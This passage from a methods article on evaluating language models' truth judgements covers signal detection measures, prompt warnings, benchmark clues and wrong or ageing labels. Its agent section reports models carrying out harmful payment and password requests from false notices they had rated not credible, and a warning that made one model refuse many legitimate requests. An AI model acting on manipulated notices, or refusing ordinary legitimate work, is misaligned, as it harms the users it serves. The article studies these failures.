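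In the no-warning condition, the AUCs were 0.755 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.672 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.726 for gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how much each kind of added text changed a model's AUC and c from their no-warning values. A positive change in AUC means better discrimination, and a positive change in c means more scepticism. "Accepted" examples are generated items that another model judged believable and likely to spread, and "rejected" examples are items that failed that test.

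| Added text | Gemma, AUC | Gemma, c | Llama, AUC | Llama, c | gpt-oss, AUC | gpt-oss, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | +0.061 | +0.09 | +0.041 | +0.14 | +0.024 | +0.35 |
| Unrelated message | −0.076 | +0.14 | −0.001 | +0.28 | −0.016 | +0.37 |
| General call for scepticism | +0.034 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.04 | +0.094 | +1.36 |
| Warning and fact-checked examples | +0.072 | −0.02 | +0.003 | −0.28 | −0.019 | +0.04 |
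| Warning and rejected examples | −0.070 | +0.23 | −0.005 | +0.33 | +0.033 | +0.34 |
| Warning and accepted examples | −0.072 | +0.12 | +0.002 | +0.31 | +0.033 | +0.38 |

On Llama, the warnings with generated examples moved c by about 0.3 and the AUC by no more than 0.005, which is close to a pure change of criterion. An unrelated message had nearly the same effect, which suggests that much of the shift came from simply having extra text in the prompt. Only a control prompt like this one can show that. On gpt-oss, the warning and the generated examples moved c by 0.34 to 0.38 and raised the AUC slightly, by up to 0.033.

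On Gemma, the warning with accepted examples made the model rate both misleading and genuine items as less credible, and made it worse at telling them apart. The average credibility rating fell from 5.94 to 5.70 for misleading items, but it fell further for genuine ones, from 6.55 to 6.19, and the AUC dropped by 0.072. The ratings of the misleading items alone would have looked like an improvement.

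Averages can also mislead by staying nearly the same when c changes. After the unrelated message, Llama's mean rating went from 5.64 to 5.69 for genuine items and stayed at 5.25 for generated ones, yet c rose by 0.28. To get c from a seven-point scale, a tester has to choose the rating at which "not credible" becomes "credible". Enough ratings can cross that cutoff to change c while others move the opposite way and keep the mean about the same. The AUC avoids this problem because it uses the whole scale.

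Some of the added texts improved discrimination, but none did so by a clear margin on all three models. On Gemma, the plain warning raised the AUC by 0.061 and the fact-checked examples raised it by 0.072, with little or no change in c. The plain warning also raised Llama's AUC by 0.041. On gpt-oss, a general call for scepticism produced the largest gain, about 0.094, along with a very large shift in c of 1.36. Kanaan and colleagues advise caution about gains near the threshold of significance, because their test treats the starting AUC as exact.

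#### Were the misleading items false?

The labels are a more serious limit. Two annotators checked 150 of the generated items and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading. None was verifiably false, and the 95% interval for the share of false items runs from 0 to 2.5%. Although instructed to mislead, the language models mostly wrote plausible reports that were true or unverifiable. The annotators often disagreed about whether an item was true or unverifiable, but they agreed fully about which items were problematic.

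These AUCs therefore measure how well the models separate restated official guidance from generated news-like text, not how well they tell true claims from false ones. A model that gave both kinds of text high ratings would often have been right, so an AUC of 0.672 here is no evidence that Llama tends to accept false claims. The results still show how added text can change c while discrimination stays the same, but the gains on Gemma may reflect better detection of style.

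In the same paper, Llama and Gemma also rated 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 items of credible news, which have firmer labels than the generated items. The average gap in credibility was 2.18 points for Llama and 2.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.61 on the generated items. Kanaan and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from recognition, since the models may have been trained on the fact-checked claims.

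#### Asking for a rating changes what follows

The study also covers 196 notices about subjects such as payments, passwords and schedules. These really were false, because their makers had invented them, and each had a legitimate counterpart. Five models first rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools, such as one for sending a payment.

The models often acted against their own ratings. After rating a notice 3 or lower out of 7, they still carried out the harmful request in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. All three warnings tested on these notices raised the AUC of the ratings in every model, by 0.02 to 0.20. But in Qwen3-14B, the plain warning only reduced harmful actions from 99% to 97%.

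In Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the plain warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. If correct actions count as hits and harmful ones as false alarms, d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43 and c rose from −0.34 to +0.76. By this measure, the model became safer because it acted less often, and it got slightly worse at choosing which notices to act on.

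When Kanaan and colleagues left out the question about credibility, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 18), so asking for the rating itself affected how the models acted. Llama's rate went from 75% to 98% and Gemini's from 29% to 48%. The increase was larger for requests involving passwords and payments (27 points) than for those about schedules and procedures (7 points).

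Asking a model to rate a claim's credibility before asking for a verdict may change the verdict. To get ratings for an ROC curve, it is therefore safer to ask for them in a separate conversation, or to read the probabilities of "true" and "false" from the same prompt that produces the verdict.

### The same problem in people

Researchers who teach people to spot false news face the same problem. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 750 people in Lahore. A three-minute video about fake news had no significant effect. The video combined with feedback on each person's earlier mistakes improved identification of fake news by 0.14 standard deviations. Identification of true news fell, but not significantly. The fall came mainly from women, who became more likely to call both kinds of news fake. The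 lesson seems to have shifted their criterion without much improving their discrimination.

People who read a language model's verdicts can also adopt its criterion. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people 40 political headlines, some with fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. ChatGPT had correctly judged 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones, and was unsure about most of the rest. The study measured "discernment", the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, which is the same as Youden's J. ChatGPT's fact checks didn't improve discernment, whereas human fact checks raised it by 18 points. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false dropped by about 13 points.

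### Where the theory's assumptions fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume the evidence is equally spread in both classes. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* with three small models answering trivia questions. The evidence was the average log-probability a model gave to its own answer, and the two classes were correct and incorrect answers. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) should give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

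Rating confidence in one's own answer isn't the same as judging a claim that someone else supplies, so the slopes for truth judgements may differ. But with a slope of 0.6, a threshold shift in the sceptical-prompt example would look like better discrimination. If the model started with an H of 0.80 and an FA of 0.40, and its threshold moved until FA was 0.20, H would fall to 0.69 instead of 0.60. The calculated d′ would rise from 1.10 to 1.33, and balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74, even though only the threshold had changed.

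The remedy is to estimate the slope s from ratings and use d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)], which is about 1.2 at both thresholds. The AUC of the ratings would also stay the same. The slope can't be estimated from a single pair of verdict rates, so a small gain in d′ that comes with a large shift in c may not reflect better discrimination.

Cacioli also tested whether temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, changes only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c but also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. One model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%, because the higher temperature changed its answers. A comparison between two methods should therefore keep the temperature fixed.

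#### Does d′ stay constant when the bias moves?

If the theory fits, a change that affects only bias should move c and leave d′ unchanged. Laubrock tested this by telling models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Across 72 comparisons, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average. In 48 of them, c moved, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share.

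d′ also moved, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Among the 14 in which the model's answers varied enough for a fair test, c shifted reliably in all of them and d′ in three. So the separation between the two measures is good but imperfect. For a model with a d′ of 1.10 and a neutral criterion, an increase of 0.14 is worth about two and a half points of balanced accuracy. A method that gains no more than this may have done nothing that an irrelevant change to the prompt wouldn't do.

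#### Stated base rates

A tester might try to set a model's criterion by telling it what share of the claims are true. If that stated share changed, an ideal judge would add the same amount to its log-odds for every claim, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by that of "false". Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77.

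Before assistant training, the models in Laubrock's test shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After it, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. Part of the excess arose because the trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general. Wording also affected the shift. Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 when the share of AI texts came first in the sentence, and by 5.61 when the share of human texts did.

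These judgements were about who wrote a text, and telling a model what share of claims are true might work differently. Still, telling it that "most of these claims are false" is a risky way to adjust its threshold. The tester has much more control with a cut-off on the model's probabilities, chosen using claims that are not in the test.

### When answers lag behind what the model represents

d′ describes the answers, and a model may hold information that doesn't reach them. Laubrock checked this with 748 pairs of true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, tried to recover whether each statement was true.

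The probes succeeded almost perfectly in all six model families, but some models' answers were far worse. Before assistant training, OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88, which means Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Both models answered "false" to nearly everything. After the first stage of assistant training, OLMo's d′ rose to 3.36 and Apertus's rose to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. The probes stayed at the ceiling throughout.

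Another probe, trained on statements without a negation, sorted negated statements backwards in both untrained models. It apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The models' answers may have gone wrong by following the same signal, although Laubrock didn't test this statement by statement.

On varied facts without negations, the gap was much smaller. OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of 1.79 before assistant training, and the probe reached 2.15. The main limit there was the knowledge stored in the model. A low d′ can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it misreads the question, and these problems need different fixes. Probes help to distinguish them, but a probe learns from labelled examples and can find information that the model never uses.

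A large rise in d′ can also be limited to the kind of text the model was trained on. In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled "human" or "AI" and mixed into ordinary training conversations. On new articles of the same kind, d′ reached 4.28, compared with −0.30 after training on the conversations alone. On short chat messages it was −0.58, worse than guessing. In chats, the features that had indicated machine-written news indicated human writing instead, but the model still based its answers on them.

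## Clues in the claims and errors in the labels

d′ and the AUC measure how closely a model's answers follow the labels. Both rise when the model knows more about the subject, but they also rise when the wording of the claims gives the labels away. Signal detection theory can't distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that has picked up a habit of the people who wrote the test. It also takes every label as correct, and many aren't.

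### What editing leaves behind

Many test sets get their false claims by editing true ones. The best-known example is FEVER, a set of 185,445 claims about Wikipedia articles. Annotators wrote claims from the articles and altered some to make them false, often by adding a negation. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", as were 88% of those containing "failed to" and 90% of those containing "yet to".

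They then trained a claim-only baseline, a classifier that reads the claim but not the evidence. FEVER has three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), and always giving the same one scores 33.3% on the development set. The baseline scored 61.7%, but it used BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia that might already have known some of the facts. A simpler classifier, whose word representations started as random numbers, still scored 54.1%.

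Without the third label, guessing scores about 50%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.09% accuracy on this two-label version for a model that reads only the claim, and 92.24% for one that also reads the evidence. The claim-only model therefore achieves more than two thirds of the other model's gain over guessing, although some of that may come from real knowledge.

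A clue can raise accuracy on one class and lower it on the other. Suppose a judge has an A_T and an A_F of 0.70, and that 40% of the false claims contain a negation but only 5% of the true ones do. If the judge starts answering "false" whenever a claim contains a negation, A_F rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82, and A_T falls to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Balanced accuracy rises by about four points and d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.34, though the judge's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed. If the percentages are reversed, so that 40% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones contain a negation, the same rule lowers A_T to 0.42 and raises A_F only to 0.715.

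In a forced choice, a clue raises both accuracies equally, so the class gap can't reveal it.

### TruthfulQA and its revisions

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, is a set of 817 questions on topics people often have false beliefs about. In its original multiple-choice form, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers are paraphrases of each other, because the makers first wrote them as references for scoring free-form answers.

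*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on this form with the question hidden. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who did the work with Mark Kurzeja. The tree's first rule discards any answer that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, if the options for what a song is about include both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", each implies the other, so neither can be right. The second rule picks the odd one out. The tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guesses among them.

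The 79.6% is an estimate from 256 questions. When Turner and Kurzeja had one of Google's Gemini models apply the rules, it got about two thirds of the questions right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

TruthfulQA's makers had seen a draft of this criticism and published a fix the day before the criticism appeared. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) paired each correct answer with a single incorrect one, chosen to be similar in format and length where possible. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out. They argued that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw, because nearly all scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, since guessing scores 50% with two options. The close match between models' scores on the two versions is more convincing.

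But the binary version had clues of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, took the 1,580 answers in its 790 pairs and computed six features from the text of each:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are different from one another.

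A logistic regression weighted these features, added them up and converted the total into a probability. Without seeing the questions, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715. Negation was the main clue. About 25% of the correct answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones, and the word "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. In FEVER, negation is instead a clue that a claim is false, so a judge that had learned FEVER's clue would do worse on TruthfulQA.

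One could defend the negations, since "nothing" is the right answer when a question asks what happens if you defy some superstition. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't be so permissive.

They also mention an earlier experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to pick the correct answer 83% of the time without seeing the question. This result is harder to interpret because many of the answers are full statements that a knowledgeable reader could judge without the question. The six features contain no subject knowledge, so they are better evidence of a clue.

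The same six features also worked, to varying degrees, on most of thirteen other benchmarks. The table lists six of them with TruthfulQA.

| Benchmark | Task | AUC from the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, binary version | Choosing the true answer | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
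| SNLI | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes–no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to predict the label. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items, along with their labels, from HaluEval QA. On those items, the features reach an AUC of 0.971.

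### How to run an audit

An audit like this takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and it is best done before releasing a test set:

1. Compute the features from the text of each claim. Leave out anything that could carry knowledge of the subject, such as a language model's representation of the sentence.
2. Divide the claims into five parts, keeping the true and false versions of the same claim together. Otherwise the classifier can learn from one version and be tested on the other.
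3. Put the features on a common scale, fit a logistic regression to four parts and score the fifth. Repeat until every claim has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
4. Calculate the AUC of these scores against the labels.
5. Swap the labels at random within pairs (or shuffle them, if the claims are unpaired) and repeat the whole procedure many times. On TruthfulQA, random labels gave an average AUC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so 0.715 was far outside the range of chance.
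6. Remove related features together to find the source of the clue. On TruthfulQA, removing only the opening negation changed the AUC by 0.001, because the negation count carried the same information. Removing both lowered it by 0.122.

To find out whether a judge uses a clue in the claims, the tester can compare the judge's accuracy on true claims (A_T) and on false claims (A_F) when the clue is present and when it is absent. A judge that treats negation as a sign of falsehood will have a higher A_F and a lower A_T on negated claims than on other claims, although some models also misread negations.

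Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) checked for clues in *FEVEROUS* by tracking the association between words and labels while they collected its 87,026 claims about Wikipedia text and tables. They also told annotators whether to make the first claim in each batch true or false, because annotators mostly wrote true claims when left to choose. A claim-only model scored 0.58, barely above the 0.56 from always choosing the most common label. On FEVER, the corresponding scores were about 0.62 and 0.33.

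The improvement is probably real, but accuracy exaggerates it, because a constant answer already scores 56%. An AUC would give a fairer comparison.

### Pruning and rewriting

A tester who finds a clue in a finished set can remove the claims that contribute most to it. For each TruthfulQA pair, Namjoo and colleagues calculate

b = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_f|,

where β_f is the weight of feature f in the logistic regression and Δ_f is the difference between the correct and incorrect answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the set as a whole. A pair whose correct answer has two extra negations therefore scores high, while one whose incorrect answer has them gets nothing for negation.

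The procedure removes the pair with the highest b, refits the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, this left 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 restored ones, and an AUC of 0.528. Refitting after each removal is essential, since removing pairs in a fixed order never brought the AUC below 0.583.

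Pruning also changed the mix of subjects. It kept 1 of 10 pairs about politics, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but all 11 in a category about mistaken locations. Many of the removed pairs concern the sort of myth TruthfulQA was built to test. Fourteen openly available models kept roughly the same ranking on the remaining pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The low AUC applies only to the six features used for pruning, so other clues may remain.

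To test whether the clue matters, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, the hedging and the extra length. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using either all of TruthfulQA or only the pruned set of 476 pairs. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full set chose the true answer in 26.7% of the new pairs and the one trained on the pruned set in 45.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Pruning significantly improved accuracy on the new pairs for five of the nine models, and made no significant difference for any of them on ordinary questions.

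So a classifier trained on TruthfulQA does learn the clue, but this doesn't show that models use it when they are only prompted with the questions. The new false answers are also rather contorted. The instructions for generating them include the example "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints." A reader could misjudge that answer without any bias towards negation.

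The alternative is to rewrite the claims, which keeps more of the set. For *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had a language model write plain-English claims about US Supreme Court decisions, then write a plausible negation of each. The first negations averaged 212 characters and often included conditions such as "unless X occurs", so their length or conditions could have revealed that they were false. A second round of rewriting turned the negations into general principles averaging 108 characters.

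Rewriting can change whether a claim is true. For example, a false legal rule can become nearly right when it loses a condition. Two annotators checked the test claims and accepted 90% of the false ones and 91% of the true ones, so the rewriting seems to have done no special harm. Claims of equal length may still contain other clues, so a claim-only baseline is worth running. Without web search, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 60.0% of the 500 test claims, compared with the 56% it would have scored by always answering with the majority label, "supported".

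### What matched versions fix

Schuster and colleagues found a way to make clues in the claim useless. They took 239 FEVER claims with their evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each, so that every claim is true according to one piece of evidence and false according to the other. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor. The new claim is that he is an American actor, and the new evidence changes his nationality to match.

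This gives four combinations per claim, 956 in total, and every word in the claims appears equally often with each label. A model that ignores the evidence therefore scores exactly 50%. Accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original development claims to 58.7% on this set for the leading system from a FEVER competition, and from 86.2% to 58.3% for BERT.

The method works only when there is evidence to swap. When a model judges claims from memory, the true and false versions must differ in their text, and that difference may be a clue to the label. TruthfulQA's answers also came in matched pairs. A tester can at least balance the obvious features. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) does this with statements about the locations of cities. Of those without a negation, 1,392 are true and 1,358 are false, and of those with one, 1,376 are true and 1,374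 are false. The word "not" therefore gives almost no information about the label.

Matching also gives the two classes the same subjects and fixes the base rate at 50%. It doesn't stop a judge from favouring one verdict, and it doesn't remove differences in familiarity, since the true version may appear on thousands of web pages and the edited one on none. A judge that accepts whatever sounds familiar will then have a high A_T and a high A_F. Recognising familiar claims is some sort of knowledge, but such a judge will also accept popular myths.

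### Wrong labels

Suppose a share e_F of the claims labelled false are really true, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors. Then

measured A_F = (1 − e_F) × A_F + e_F × (1 − A_T).

The same formula gives the measured A_T, with the classes exchanged. If a judge's real A_T and A_F are both 0.95, and 10% of the "false" labels and 2% of the "true" labels are wrong, its measured A_F is 0.86 and its measured A_T is 0.93. The label errors create a seven-point gap between the classes, even though the judge is equally accurate on both. A perfect judge would have a measured A_F of only 0.90, so label errors can lower the best models' scores more than their own mistakes do.

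Labels in current use do contain errors on this scale. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks where a model checks a statement against a document. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). Judging by the counts for each class, more than half the corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", so the original labels would have made an accurate model look too ready to accept claims.

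Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases also changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, had been second with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. On the cleaned set, o1 scored 85.4 and came second, while MiniCheck scored 81.2 and came fifth.

The cleaning method may have favoured some models. The search began with examples where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label, so it could not catch wrong labels that all four agreed with. The annotators then judged the models' reasoning, so they read the argument against the label first. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models may give similar verdicts.

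Wrong labels also spread when later benchmarks copy them unchanged, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows. Item response theory estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers, so researchers can flag suspicious items without checking them all by hand. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

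A label can also be wrong because it records how someone made the claim. Kanaan and colleagues had language models write items meant to mislead readers, but the items turned out to be mostly true.

### Labels that go out of date

Other labels were right when the test came out but have since become wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used an automatic lookup to find current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, the recorded answer was out of date for 36.88% of the time-sensitive questions in TruthfulQA and 63.78% of those in BoolQ. The lookup was right only about 90% of the time, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

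Outdated labels penalize a model more when its knowledge is more current. GPT-4o-mini gave an answer that was correct in 2025 but wrong according to the label for 23.13% of TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions. The figure was 11.25% for Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model.

Ageing should mostly reduce A_T in a test of true and false claims. A true claim about a current champion or the largest country becomes false when the facts change, but few false claims become true. Schuster and colleagues cite the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A model that uses the updated fact now rejects this claim, although it is still labelled true.

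Sometimes a label of "false" later becomes uncertain at best, as it did for the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in 2020, then allowed them again in May 2021 because the idea had begun to attract serious attention (Lu and Setiawan, 2026, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*).

Putting a date in the claim solves most of the problem of labels going out of date. CaseFacts instead gives claims that rest on overturned decisions a third label, "overruled", although annotators accepted only 74% of those claims. A tester can also define truth by a supplied document. The document can then be old, as long as the prompt makes clear that the model should follow it.

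### Claims that are neither true nor false

Some claims are too ambiguous to have a correct verdict. The ambiguous examples in Seo and colleagues' set often lacked context or used a phrase with two meanings. To judge one of them, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. If the tester labels such claims true or false anyway, the measured accuracies partly reflect whether the model and the annotator resolve the ambiguity the same way.

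Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and put them in a separate class called "neither". Labelling them false would raise the A_F of any model that rejects names it doesn't recognise.

They also point out that a claim can be true or false in the world but neither to a model whose training data contained nothing on the subject. The model's verdict then can't depend on whether the claim is true. If it answers "true" to a share r of these claims, its A_T on them is r and its A_F is 1 − r, so the two always add up to 1. A cautious model, with r near 0, will label nearly all of these claims false, getting nearly all the true ones wrong and nearly all the false ones right.

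### Memorised fact-checks and recent events

Fact-checkers publish their verdicts online, where companies collect text to train language models, so a model's training data may include the answer to a test claim. To check for this, Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 real claims without evidence, then repeated the test with the names of people, places and organisations masked.

| | Original claims | Names masked | Always "false" |
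|---|---|---|---|
| A_T | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| A_F | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |

Masking the names halved d′, from 0.82 to 0.41, and raised c from 0.61 to 1.33, which means the model became worse at telling true claims from false ones and called more claims false. Accuracy fell by only three points because 68% of the claims were false. After masking, A_T and A_F added up to 1.07, close to the 1 expected from a judge whose answers don't depend on whether a claim is true.

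Lu and Setiawan take the fall in A_T as evidence that the model had memorised outcomes. But masking can also make a claim impossible to judge, with or without memorised verdicts. In one masked claim, an unnamed place has developed a new vaccine against an unnamed person, because the software labelled COVID-19 as a person. A control gives their interpretation more support, because masking had the opposite effect on a model trained too early to have seen the outcomes.

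Evidence found by searching can leak the answer too. On the same benchmark, accuracy was 78.2% when the model saw only evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% when it saw all the evidence. About half the gain came from documents published after the claim. The rest came from having more evidence, since restricting the evidence by date also excluded many undated pages. On a second benchmark, where only 4.1% of the evidence was later than the claim, accuracy was almost the same with or without the restriction.

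To guard against memorised answers, researchers usually test models on claims made after their training data ends. Accuracy can drop sharply on these claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on claims from 2025 onwards. Part of the drop could come from a different share of true claims or from harder subjects, and the overall accuracies don't show which class became less accurate. If GPT-4o rejects claims it doesn't recognise, as Qwen3-14B did, most of the loss would be in A_T.

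Yet *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that models can do surprisingly well on claims made after their advertised cutoff. A likely reason is that new claims may concern old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared fact-checking articles written by six models with the published ones, for claims from the last quarter of 2025. Some matched closely even though the models' training data ended earlier. Four of the closest matches concerned past events, established policies and other facts that were already public. To prevent models from relying on memory, testers therefore have to date the facts behind each claim as well as the claim itself.

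## Question wording, negation and the pull of "yes" and "no"

The same model can give opposite verdicts on a claim depending on how the tester words the question, even when the claim is labeled correctly and its text contains no clues to the label. Some models answer "no" both when asked whether a claim is true and when asked whether it is false.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A tester can reverse the question, negate the claim or attribute it to someone. The table applies these changes to a true claim, that the city of Bokaro is in India.

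| Question | Correct answer | An error lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Bokaro is in India? | Yes | A_T |
| Is it false that Bokaro is in India? | No | A_T |
| Is it true that Bokaro is not in India? | No | A_F |
| Ravi believes that Bokaro is in India. Is it true that Bokaro is in India? | Yes | A_T |
| Ravi believes that Bokaro is in India. Does Ravi believe that Bokaro is in India? | Yes | Neither |

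Asking "is it false?" instead of "is it true?" changes the question's polarity, so "yes" and "no" swap meanings while the claim and its label stay the same. Adding "not" to the claim creates a new claim with the opposite label. If the original claim is true, both changes make "no" the correct answer, but grouping them as "negated items" would mix errors on true claims with errors on false ones.

Naming a speaker doesn't change the claim or its label. The label still determines the right answer if the question is about Bokaro, but not if it is about what Ravi believes.

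Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to tell a real bias against acting from a preference for the word "no". Comparing class gaps does the same for judgements of truth. Call the class gap (A_T − A_F) G_t when the question is "is it true?" and G_f when it is "is it false?". A model that is sceptical of claims has a negative gap with both questions. A model that simply likes the word "no" has a negative gap with the first question and a positive gap with the second. So

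leaning towards the verdict "true" = (G_t + G_f) / 2

pull towards the word "yes" = (G_t − G_f) / 2.

Suppose a model would judge 75% of each class correctly, but a bias toward "no" changes 15% of its answers in each class from "yes" to "no". With "is it true?", A_T is 60% and A_F is 90%. With "is it false?", A_T is 90% and A_F is 60%. The leaning is 0 and the pull is −30 points.

### The probability-operator benchmark

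In July 2026, Hasan and colleagues published a benchmark that uses questions of both polarities. Its 14,320 prompts test what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir will probably be at the party" implies that he might be there, but not the reverse. The prompts cover ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones, with varied names, activities and question forms.

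The task tests inference from a prompt that contains all the information a model needs, so the results don't show how strongly a model would favour "yes" or "no" when it has to recall facts.

Crossing validity with polarity gives four cells. "Yes" is correct for plain questions about valid inferences and negated questions about invalid ones, and "no" is correct in the other two cells. Hasan and colleagues average the cells in pairs:

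Yes-correct accuracy = ½ (valid, plain + invalid, negated)

No-correct accuracy = ½ (valid, negated + invalid, plain)

The bias is the first figure minus the second, and the floor is the lower of the two. This floor compares the two answer words, whereas a floor based on A_T and A_F compares the two verdicts. If valid inferences are treated as true claims and invalid ones as false claims, the bias equals (G_t − G_f) / 2, which is the pull towards "yes".

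Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level expected from random guessing. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Accuracy | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 81.8% | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 75.6% | −0.25 | 0.570 |
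| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.445 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.544 | 46.3% | +0.03 | 0.469 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.406 | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.169 | 60.7% | −0.60 | 0.287 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.953 | 0.087 | 0.349 | 0.942 | 55.6% | +0.73 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 54.8% | +0.84 | 0.095 |

Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% overall by answering "yes" to nearly everything. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate overall and had almost no bias toward either answer, but its accuracy was close to chance in every cell.

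Results for Granite 3.2 8B, a small IBM model, show how misleading it can be to test with only plain or only negated questions. Its accuracy gap between valid and invalid inferences is −50 points on plain questions, which looks like strong scepticism, but +69 points on negated ones, which looks like credulity. The formulas give a 60-point pull towards "no" and a leaning of only 10 points towards accepting inferences.

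All these figures come from answers given with little or no reasoning. Hasan and colleagues scored the first word of each answer, switched reasoning off in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. The same models might do better if they could work through the inference first. DeepSeek-R1 7B came last, with a floor of 0.001, partly because 61.5% of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no" and so counted as wrong.

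#### Why the best models scored so low

Negation isn't the main problem for the weaker models. On the plain questions alone, only 10 of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and Qwen3 0.6B has a floor of 0.030.

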